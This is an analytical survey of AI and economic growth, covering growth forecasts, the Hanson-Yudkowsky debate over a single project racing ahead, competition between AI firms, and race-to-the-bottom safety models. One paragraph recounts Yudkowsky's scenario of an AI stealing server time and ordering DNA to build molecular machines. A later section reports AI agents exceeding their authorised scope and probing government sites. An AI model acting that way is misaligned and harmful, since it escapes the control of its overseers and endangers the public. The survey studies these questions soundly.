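Newer figures for the capital share lead to a similar conclusion. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share in US private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent in about 150 years. If the trend is measured from 1950, when the share was 35 per cent, it would take about 600 years, so the date depends mostly on the starting year.

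The capital share may also be the wrong sign to watch. It approaches 100 per cent if machines substitute easily for everything else, which is the case Nordhaus had in mind. With weak links, growth can accelerate for a long time while the share hardly changes, as happens in one simulation by Aghion and colleagues and one by Jones and Tonetti. The productivity test doesn't have this weakness, but it can only detect an acceleration that has already begun. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that cheaper computing did not cause a singularity, but much weaker evidence about machines that can take over most human work, since none existed in the period his data cover.

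### Forecasts for AI and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data choices that year and estimated 0.7 points. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) made separate projections for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points.

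These estimates imply that after ten years the economy would be about 1, 7 and 9 per cent more productive than it would otherwise have been. Growth of 30 per cent a year would multiply output by nearly fourteen over the same period.

Filippucci and colleagues considered cost disease because they expect large gains in knowledge-intensive services and small ones in manual work. Cost disease reduced their estimate of the total gain only slightly if customers switched readily between industries or if workers and capital could move. Bottlenecks are therefore not the main reason their estimate is small. The size of such an estimate depends mainly on how much of the economy's work AI improves and how much it lowers the cost of that work. If AI reduced the cost of a tenth of all work by a quarter, for example, productivity would rise by about 2.5 per cent, whatever the elasticity.

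Forecasts of explosive growth start from a different assumption, that AI can replace people in nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti list several works that explore this possibility, including Davidson's 2021 report and a 2025 publication by Epoch AI on GATE, its model of AI and growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth on this assumption. After considering objections such as regulation and a preference for human services, they judged explosive growth by 2100 to be about as likely as not if AI could do almost everything. This estimate does not cover the probability that such AI will exist.

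Permanent bottlenecks still allow very large temporary gains, as the review points out. If people always have to do a tenth of all tasks, output might never exceed ten times its present level, but how quickly it reaches that limit depends on the pace of automation and investment. An economy that got there in eight years would grow by 33 per cent a year on the way, which meets the usual definition of explosive growth. If it took fifty years, growth would be less than 5 per cent a year.

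The elasticity of substitution matters most when AI does much of the work but not all of it. If AI affects only a small part of the economy, the gain is modest at almost any elasticity below 1. If machines do everything, no weak links remain. But if they do 80 or 90 per cent of the work, an elasticity of 0.3 leads to a very different economy from an elasticity of 0.75.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. This explanation is only partly right, because Jones and Tonetti get both slow growth and infinite income from the same low elasticity. A critique written after its author heard Jones speak, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), comes closer because it also disputes his timing. Its writer expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario, as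 the critique describes it, reaches 13 per cent by then. The writer thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up US growth, which has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He thinks growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks, so the large gains will come late.

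## One project or a competitive market: the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

Growth models like Jones's treat the economy as a whole, so they do not predict who would control the gains if AI sped up research. One project might pull so far ahead that nobody could compete with it, or thousands of firms might improve together. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on their shared blog. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

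### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson started from the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes the improvements run in a loop, so that tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the links are strong, all the tools can get better very quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history had much effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

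Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist studying the business plan of "UberTool Corp". The company plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what could persuade anyone that the chance was even that high.

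Yudkowsky replied that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains or human brains. He would also be "highly skeptical" of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who truly believed in their tools would not act that way. The remark resembles his 2004 complaint that investors ask the wrong questions, and it now looks wrong. Anthropic put its plan to "close the loop" in a share prospectus, and no company can raise hundreds of billions of dollars for chips without discussing returns.

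Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without becoming radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use the tools.

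### Why some winners win by a lot

Hanson then listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm outdoes its rivals, for example in designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when rivals can find out what the leader is doing, or when firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

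Yudkowsky agreed with the factors and added others. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. He also thought that competitors with very different designs would vary more in their success. He believed that these two factors, together with the advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs would benefit more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

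A scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper shows how little he thought such an AI would need from people. The AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals time on more servers. Once it can predict the structure of proteins, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machines, then uses those machines to build faster processors. The laboratories receive their usual fee and no share of the gains. The scenario depends on the AI getting difficult physical engineering right after very few orders. If building molecular machines also takes thousands of small insights, many of them from failed experiments, the AI would have to wait for experimental results or get help from people who already had those insights.

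The two men differed on one technical premise and three economic ones.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do large gains in capability come from? | Many small improvements | Mostly from the system's basic design | Technical |
| How much do rivals gain from each advance? | Nearly as much as the inventor | Very little | Economic (spillovers) |
| Does a project need parts and ideas from outside? | Yes, from a great many specialists | Only a few routine purchases | Economic (trade) |
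| Does an early lead grow? | No more than it does for human teams | Yes, because each gain speeds up the next | Economic (cumulative advantage) |

### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought Hanson back to the subject. Bostrom thought one project was likely to gain a decisive advantage unless developers collaborated extensively beforehand. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and that this might greatly speed up economic growth. But he could not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts with a machine that a single person can usually beat and within weeks has one that can take over the world.

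1. Intelligence is the ability to do many different mental tasks. Brains and computers both do them by combining modules, each good at something specific.
2. A system that innovates much better across the board therefore needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
3. The rest of the world is already trying to improve its modules, and teams that succeed usually sell access to the result.
4. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps people outside the project nearly as much as people inside it.
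5. A small project therefore can't out-innovate everyone else. If it keeps its work secret, it also gives up the revenue it needs to grow.

Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" will be powerful and will involve iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places.

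The second step looks much weaker than it did in 2014. Developers now use a fairly general method to train one large network that can write code, translate and do mathematics, and an improvement to the method can improve all of these at once. Hanson also wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now seems far too slow. His evidence that basic design matters little was his own nine years in AI research, which ended in the mid-1990s. But Yudkowsky didn't foresee modern AI either. He has since written that deep learning became more general much earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson.

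Hanson has given other evidence that progress comes mostly from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that no academic field makes "lumpy" progress, judging by citations per paper, and that research on innovation finds mostly small advances with an occasional larger one. But citations are a poor measure of what an idea adds to a machine's abilities, and one large advance might be enough for an explosion. In a 2023 podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he added that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. However, firms cannot copy their best employees or redesign their employees' brains, and Yudkowsky expects those abilities to be decisive.

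Hanson allowed one exception. A computer emulation of a human brain is not very useful until it fully works, so the first team to get one working might make a sudden gain.

### How much has to leak

The fourth step, on spillovers, does not depend on modules. If every rival can adopt a new training method within weeks, it hardly matters that the method was one big idea.

A simple calculation shows how complete the spillover has to be. Suppose one project does 1 per cent of the world's AI research and doubles its research speed in each round of improvement. Outsiders learn something from the project's work and speed up too, but by less.

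| Increase in outsiders' speed each round | Rounds until the project does more research than everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 100% | never |

Even if outsiders get half the benefit, the project overtakes them after sixteen rounds. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if spillovers are nearly complete, the rounds are slow, or the gains run out early. Yudkowsky's depends on the equally demanding assumption that the project can keep doubling its speed every round with little help. The calculation also leaves out the progress outsiders make by themselves, which would probably be large because they start with 99 per cent of the research.

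A reader on Overcoming Bias raised a similar objection, arguing that some inventions change the world by reorganising what already exists. Malcolm McLean, for example, made the shipping container the unit of transport instead of the cargo inside it. An AI that thought of such ideas, the reader argued, would not need thousands of better modules. But containers transformed trade because shipping lines and ports around the world adopted them, which also makes them a good example of spillover.

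### Which field's abstractions to trust

Hanson came to see the dispute as a conflict between abstractions from different fields. Economists think in terms of firms, trade and the spread of ideas, while people with a computing background may think first of a system's architecture. In the discussion of a later post on Overcoming Bias, he insisted that his account was "completely symmetric" between the two sides. After reading part of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, he concluded that Yudkowsky thinks one project could grow much faster than others mainly because architecture matters so much.

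One reader disagreed with his diagnosis, writing that economists could easily model a foom, though they would need assumptions that are unusual in their field. A model with adjustable numbers could produce either outcome, and the two sides could then argue about the numbers. This seems right. Burtsev's model of two companies already has one number for how much a company gains from its own advances and another for how much its rival gains. Hanson and Yudkowsky each made claims about both quantities in 2008 without estimating either.

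Another reader pointed out that no blacksmith took over the world with industry, but Europe largely did. AI companies might be like blacksmiths, a few of whom got rich, or like countries, several of which became powerful together. If they are more like continents, Yudkowsky could be right. Hanson's economic evidence comes mostly from competition between firms, so it does not show which comparison fits.

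One economist, writing for Econlib (2013), thought the question was not worth asking. The economist sided with Hanson on what would happen if superintelligence arrived, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. The economist's "obvious reasons to yawn" included the claim that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

### Changes of leader since 2024

Epoch AI has since calculated how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and half of them lost it within about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. This pattern looks like Hanson's competitive market and very unlike UberTool.

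However, the count tracks models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one in first place. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row. It led for another 161 days in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. On the scores published with the count, OpenAI also held first place from December 2025 to June 2026. Globaia, using later data from the same index, counts 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4.

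Many of the leads were also too small to matter. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty of more than ten points. In a slightly earlier edition of the scores, which Epoch AI used for a different comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led for two weeks during OpenAI's run. It is safer to conclude that several companies were nearly level than that the lead kept passing between them. Either way, an early lead did not let any company pull far ahead of the others.

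### How far behind the followers are

The time followers take to catch up is the closest measure we have of spillovers. Open-weight models are a useful test because any competitor can download and run them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score.

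Other comparisons give somewhat different results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cybersecurity skills. The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how many days open models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
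| Best open models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

These lags are short compared with the time it takes to build a factory or train a scientist, which supports Hanson. But they don't show how the followers caught up. A company might copy a published method, hire a rival's staff, train its model on a rival model's answers, or make the same discovery independently. The first three are spillovers, and a secretive leader could prevent some of them.

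Epoch AI also gives two reasons its four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers put more effort into public ones. And the companies with the best closed models don't always release them.

Customers are using open models despite the lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that Fireworks alone now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March. Some investors fear that AI models will become a commodity, sold at little more than cost. UberTool's backers would have had the same worry if its tools had leaked every few months.

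Trade between companies fits Hanson's account too. When Anthropic grows, so does the income of Amazon and SpaceXAI, which supply it with compute but also develop their own models. But Hanson's argument was about a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and a company with about $800 billion in compute commitments is no longer a good example of one.

Competition between companies can also hide one country's dominance, as the reader who mentioned Europe suggested. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

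### Leads after AI can do the research

A Yudkowsky supporter could accept all these figures. Both men expected a period of ordinary competition before any machine could do all of AI research. Yudkowsky is most confident of a sudden takeoff once an AI is well above John von Neumann's level, and says he is less sure the further the AI is below that level. His 2013 paper describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 from layers of uranium bricks and graphite. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself only at the 57th layer. Someone who knew no physics and had watched the first 56 go on would have had no reason to expect anything new from the next one. Seventeen changes of leader are therefore weak evidence against a foom, though they count against anyone who expected a lasting monopoly to form earlier.

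A lag of a few months could also matter much more if research sped up. If research speed doubles every year, a company four months ahead is about 26 per cent faster than its follower. If it doubles every month, the same company is sixteen times as fast. Followers would presumably use AI as well, and might then catch up in days. The question for Hanson's side is whether lags would shrink at least as fast as progress sped up. Nobody has data on this, because no company has yet automated all of its research.

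Secrecy would make it harder for the gaps between developers to shrink, and companies have begun to restrict some of their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix them before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them. The model had no score in the index used to count the 17 leaders, so such counts could miss a restricted model that is ahead of every ranked one.

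Anthropic let partners use Mythos, whereas UberTool would have kept such a model for its own engineers. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models internal once those models can carry out AI research. Those companies would give up revenue, as Hanson argued, while rivals four months behind competed for the same customers.

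## What markets pay AI developers to build

A company that keeps its best model for its own research gives up sales now in the hope of a better model later. Economists study this and similar choices about AI with the theory of directed technical change, which holds that profit steers invention towards some technologies and away from others. An AI industry could therefore grow very fast while making products that do little to speed up AI research, or it could put most of its effort into research and neglect ordinary customers.

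### How profit steers invention

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Acemoglu later added that inventors prefer large markets, because an invention costs about the same to develop however many people use it. The two effects often conflict, since plentiful inputs tend to be cheap. In Acemoglu's model, an input that becomes more plentiful attracts more invention if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

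A rough formula covers both effects:

yearly profit from an improvement = percentage saved × spending on the input × share of the saving that the inventor keeps

Automating a type of work is more profitable when the workers are paid more and when there are more of them. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and other firms employ 2 million office workers at $60,000. Replacing one researcher saves about seventeen times as much as replacing one office worker, but a tool that cuts salary costs by a tenth would save $500 million a year on the researchers and $12 billion a year on the office workers. On these figures, an AI company would make the office tool first, unless faster research has value to it beyond the salaries saved.

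Writers on both sides have mostly left this choice out. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change and the decision to automate AI research among the things their model still needs. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most economists who study AI ignore recursive self-improvement, while most work on explosive growth ignores the constraints of running an AI company.

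### Narrow tools or general agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that demand would favour AI services over the self-improving agent that Good and Bostrom had imagined. Customers want particular tasks done, such as translating a document or designing a part. Developers can meet that demand with many specialised systems, including some that develop new services. AI research would then become increasingly automated, and could speed up greatly, without any system rewriting itself. Once people could buy almost any task as a service, a general agent with its own goals would add little, so developers would have less reason to build one.

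Drexler also described an economic advantage of developing AI centrally. If a thousand copies of a system work for one day and report back what happened, the developer gains almost three years of experience. It can spread the cost of training over all the copies and improve each one with a download. His example was Tesla, which was then adding about 100,000 cars with self-driving hardware each year and learning from all of them.

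The weak point in the case for specialised services is the cost of building so many of them. Suppose each service costs $10 million to develop, while a general model costs $5 billion once and another $1 million to adapt to each task. For a hundred tasks, the specialised services cost $1 billion and the general model costs $5.1 billion. For a thousand tasks, the services cost $10 billion and the general model costs $6 billion. The general model becomes cheaper at around 560 tasks, so the case for generality gets stronger as the market covers more tasks.

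Developers did choose general models, but this counts against Drexler less than it might seem to. He allowed for broad services, and a company that trains one model and rents it out for millions of separate jobs fits his description fairly well. In his later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he noted that the most striking use of AI in AI development was language models helping to train language models, again with no system modifying itself. He seems to have underestimated demand for agents. Customers will usually pay more for a finished job than for help with each step, and companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks. Still, if Drexler is right that automated research needs no single agent, a market that preferred narrow tools would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

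### Replacing workers or helping them

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has warned that developers, employers and governments have too much incentive to imitate human workers and too little to extend what workers can do. One reason is that replacing a worker can be worth more to an employer than making the worker more productive. If a worker costs $60,000 a year, a machine that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000 a year, while a tool that makes the worker 20 per cent more productive is worth about $12,000, unless it also lets the firm sell something new.

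Acemoglu and Restrepo add that taxes can make it profitable to replace workers even when doing so wastes resources. Suppose $12,000 of the $60,000 is tax on labour, and an untaxed machine does the job for $55,000. The employer saves $5,000 by switching, but the machine costs $7,000 more than the worker received, and the government loses $12,000 in revenue.

The inventor doesn't fully control whether a product helps workers or replaces them. In Empiricrafting's *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that automating one task in a job can make the remaining tasks more valuable, because workers can give them more attention. An AI researcher who no longer has to write code can spend the whole day choosing experiments. Her work becomes more valuable until AI can choose experiments too, and then its value may fall sharply. In that case, the same line of products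 would have helped her for several years before replacing her.

Whether AI helps workers or replaces them matters more for an intelligence explosion than whether it is a tool or an agent. As long as AI only helps researchers, the number of researchers limits the pace of progress. Any incentive to replace workers therefore also favours self-sustaining acceleration, even if employers only want to spend less on wages.

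### Selling AI or using it to improve AI

An imaginary company that spends $50 billion a year on compute illustrates the third choice. A new method makes its chips 1 per cent more productive, which saves about $500 million a year. If the company keeps the method secret for a year, it keeps all of those savings. If rivals match the method after four months, roughly how far open models lagged in early 2026, competition then forces prices down by the amount saved, and customers get the benefit. The company keeps four months' savings, or about $167 million.

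| Yearly spending on compute | Gain if the method stays secret for a year | Gain if rivals match it after four months | Gain if rivals match it after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $17 million | $4 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $167 million | $42 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1.7 billion | $417 million |

The incentive for self-improvement thus grows with the size of the company and shrinks as rivals copy faster. Suppose the company could have sold the compute it used to find the method for $300 million. If it spends $50 billion a year on compute, research pays better than selling only if the method stays secret for more than seven months. If rivals always need four months to copy the method, research pays better once the company spends more than $90 billion a year. A company whose compute budget is growing quickly may therefore switch from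 selling compute to using it for research without any change in its technology.

If an acceleration made research and copying both ten times as fast, the company would find ten times as many improvements a year but keep each one to itself for only twelve days. Each would earn about $17 million instead of $167 million. The research would still be worth doing only if each improvement also cost about a tenth as much to find, which cheap AI researchers might make possible. Aghion and colleagues argue similarly that human research stops being profitable as innovations come faster.

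The company's gain can be smaller or larger than the gain to the industry. If four companies each spend $50 billion, the method saves them a combined $1.5 billion in its first year, of which the inventor keeps only a ninth. That makes the incentive to develop such methods too weak. But a four-month lead can also win customers from rivals, which earns the inventor money without making the industry more productive. That can make the incentive too strong. AI companies also capture only part of the value of the AI they sell. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them.

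Coding models partly spare AI companies the choice between serving customers and advancing their own research. These models have a large market among other firms, and they also do much of the work in AI research. Improvements that customers pay for therefore make the next model cheaper to develop. This may explain why AI has advanced so much further in coding than in other skills, although code is also unusually easy to check.

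### Whether research or ordinary work is worth more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI companies will earn more from automating ordinary work than from automating research. Many industry leaders disagree. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have mostly described AI's benefits as scientific discoveries, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected its effect on science to "surpass everything else".

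Erdil and Barnett start with how much research has contributed to growth. US output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. According to official statistics, research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about the same. Together, private and public research account for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from practice, better management and the spread of existing knowledge.

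They then compare US spending on research with spending on capital and labour. US firms invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in research, and the economy spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The market for automating labour in general is therefore far larger than the market for automating research. Firms also capture little of the value of their research, so they will pay less for a machine that does it.

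The estimate of a fifth is probably too low, because better technology also makes new equipment worth buying. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, standard growth theory implies that each point of technical progress eventually raises output per hour by about 1.7 points. Research would then account for about 35 per cent of the growth. Epoch AI makes another high estimate by assuming that research causes all technical progress, and still finds that extra research spending raises output only half as much as extra labour. Epoch AI's main point therefore holds under both higher estimates.

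They are less convincing about which jobs AI will automate first. They listed fourteen tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. They concluded that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's. But AI research doesn't involve this kind of lab work, and by Anthropic's own count Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, while most executives elsewhere have reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment. So far, the research that matters most for an intelligence explosion seems to be an exception to the order they predicted.

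People who expect AI to automate research first can also accept most of the numbers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes their view as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion", in which ordinary work is the main source of income and automating research is the quickest way to reach it. Suppose a company expects eventually to earn about $180 billion a year, equal to 1 per cent of what Americans are paid for their work. Research that brings that income forward by a year is worth up to $180 billion. Even if rivals catch up after four months, it is worth $60 billion, far more than any saving on chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its two authors agreed that AI would eventually match people at virtually everything, but denied that this made research the main source of value. Both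 sides can be right, because most of the value may come from ordinary work even if companies automate research first to reach it.

### Learning from paying customers

The research-first plan works only if AI systems can learn ordinary jobs inside a data centre. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that they mostly can't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The argument has the following steps.

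1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work.
3. Learning faster from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't help either, because the simulator would have to know in advance what customers, voters or opponents will do. In a market, people reveal what they want only when they choose.
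5. AI companies can therefore get the practice they need only by putting their systems to work in the economy, or by running businesses themselves.

An isolated laboratory would keep improving its test scores without knowing whether its systems had become better at anything else. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known coding test. If that happens in coding, where checking is easy, the problem should be much worse in negotiation or management.

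Reed's argument is strong for jobs that depend on how other people react, but weak for mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It also leaves open how much practice is enough. People learn most jobs in months, and a thousand copies of an AI system could pool their experience, as Drexler described. But they would still have to wait six weeks to learn the outcome of a six-week negotiation.

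If Reed is right, a company that keeps its best model to itself loses both revenue and practice. It would do better to release the model early, which would give rivals more chance to copy it. Directed technical change and the need for practice would then both favour a gradual, visible spread of AI through the economy over a sudden advance inside one company.

### The rewards for going faster

Incentives also affect how fast companies move. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, because people might not want to build the necessary machines or might stop others from building them. But he doubted that this could last indefinitely. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't ban AI, because a ban would make it more likely that another country built it first.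 He also expected financial and military competition to push developers towards ignoring safety constraints.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing to another team's safe AI. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

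When every team knows the others' capabilities, the result is very simple:

safety of the leading team = its lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

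The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as cutting safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no one's capability, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

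More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, information raises it too, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is slightly behind. Companies can see roughly where they stand from public rankings such as Epoch AI's index, so the real industry is closest to the last column.

The percentages depend on assumptions that don't describe a market: nobody earns anything before the race ends, only one team wins, and care always slows a team down. Real companies sell many models along the way, and customers may pay more for a carefully built one. The relation between a company's lead and its caution is more useful than the percentages because people can check it against what companies do.

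### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's safety policy comes very close to the formula. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence for Chalmers's view of competition, since Anthropic had made the pledge voluntarily and gave it up while rivals were close behind.

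OpenAI's behaviour fits the formula less well. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI had also stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards. Several companies had been nearly level a few months before, so under the formula OpenAI had almost no room for caution.

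One explanation is that OpenAI itself would have borne the cost of a failure. In the race model, a disaster harms every team equally, but a company whose AI agent exceeds its instructions loses customers and risks lawsuits. Markets reward this kind of safety because buyers want it. They reward companies much less for preventing harm to people who are not customers.

Another is that a short pause costs less than losing a race. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If a two-week pause delayed all later growth by two weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 4 per cent lower than without the pause. A two-month pause would lower it by about 17 per cent, and a year-long pause by two-thirds. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The events of September therefore show that incentives allow short pauses, but give little evidence about whether a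 company would accept a long one.

The heads of AI companies also began to call for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own and that Altman promised to match it. The other two steps need rivals to agree. One would expect this split in a race, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind but risks its position if it slows down alone. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

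Later events give little sign that the incentives have changed. Anthropic's prospectus, which included a plan to close the loop, appeared about six weeks after Amodei's essay, and in December the best open models were still only months behind the leading ones. A leading developer that pauses for a few months can therefore expect others to catch up, whatever agreements the other leaders have signed.

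### Growth as a source of danger

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo makes a more radical claim, that competition for growth would be dangerous even if engineers solved every technical problem of controlling AI. Kurzweil had argued that open markets were the best way to keep AI in line with human interests. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, replies that markets select the firms that grow fastest, whatever their founders wanted. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep:

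retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

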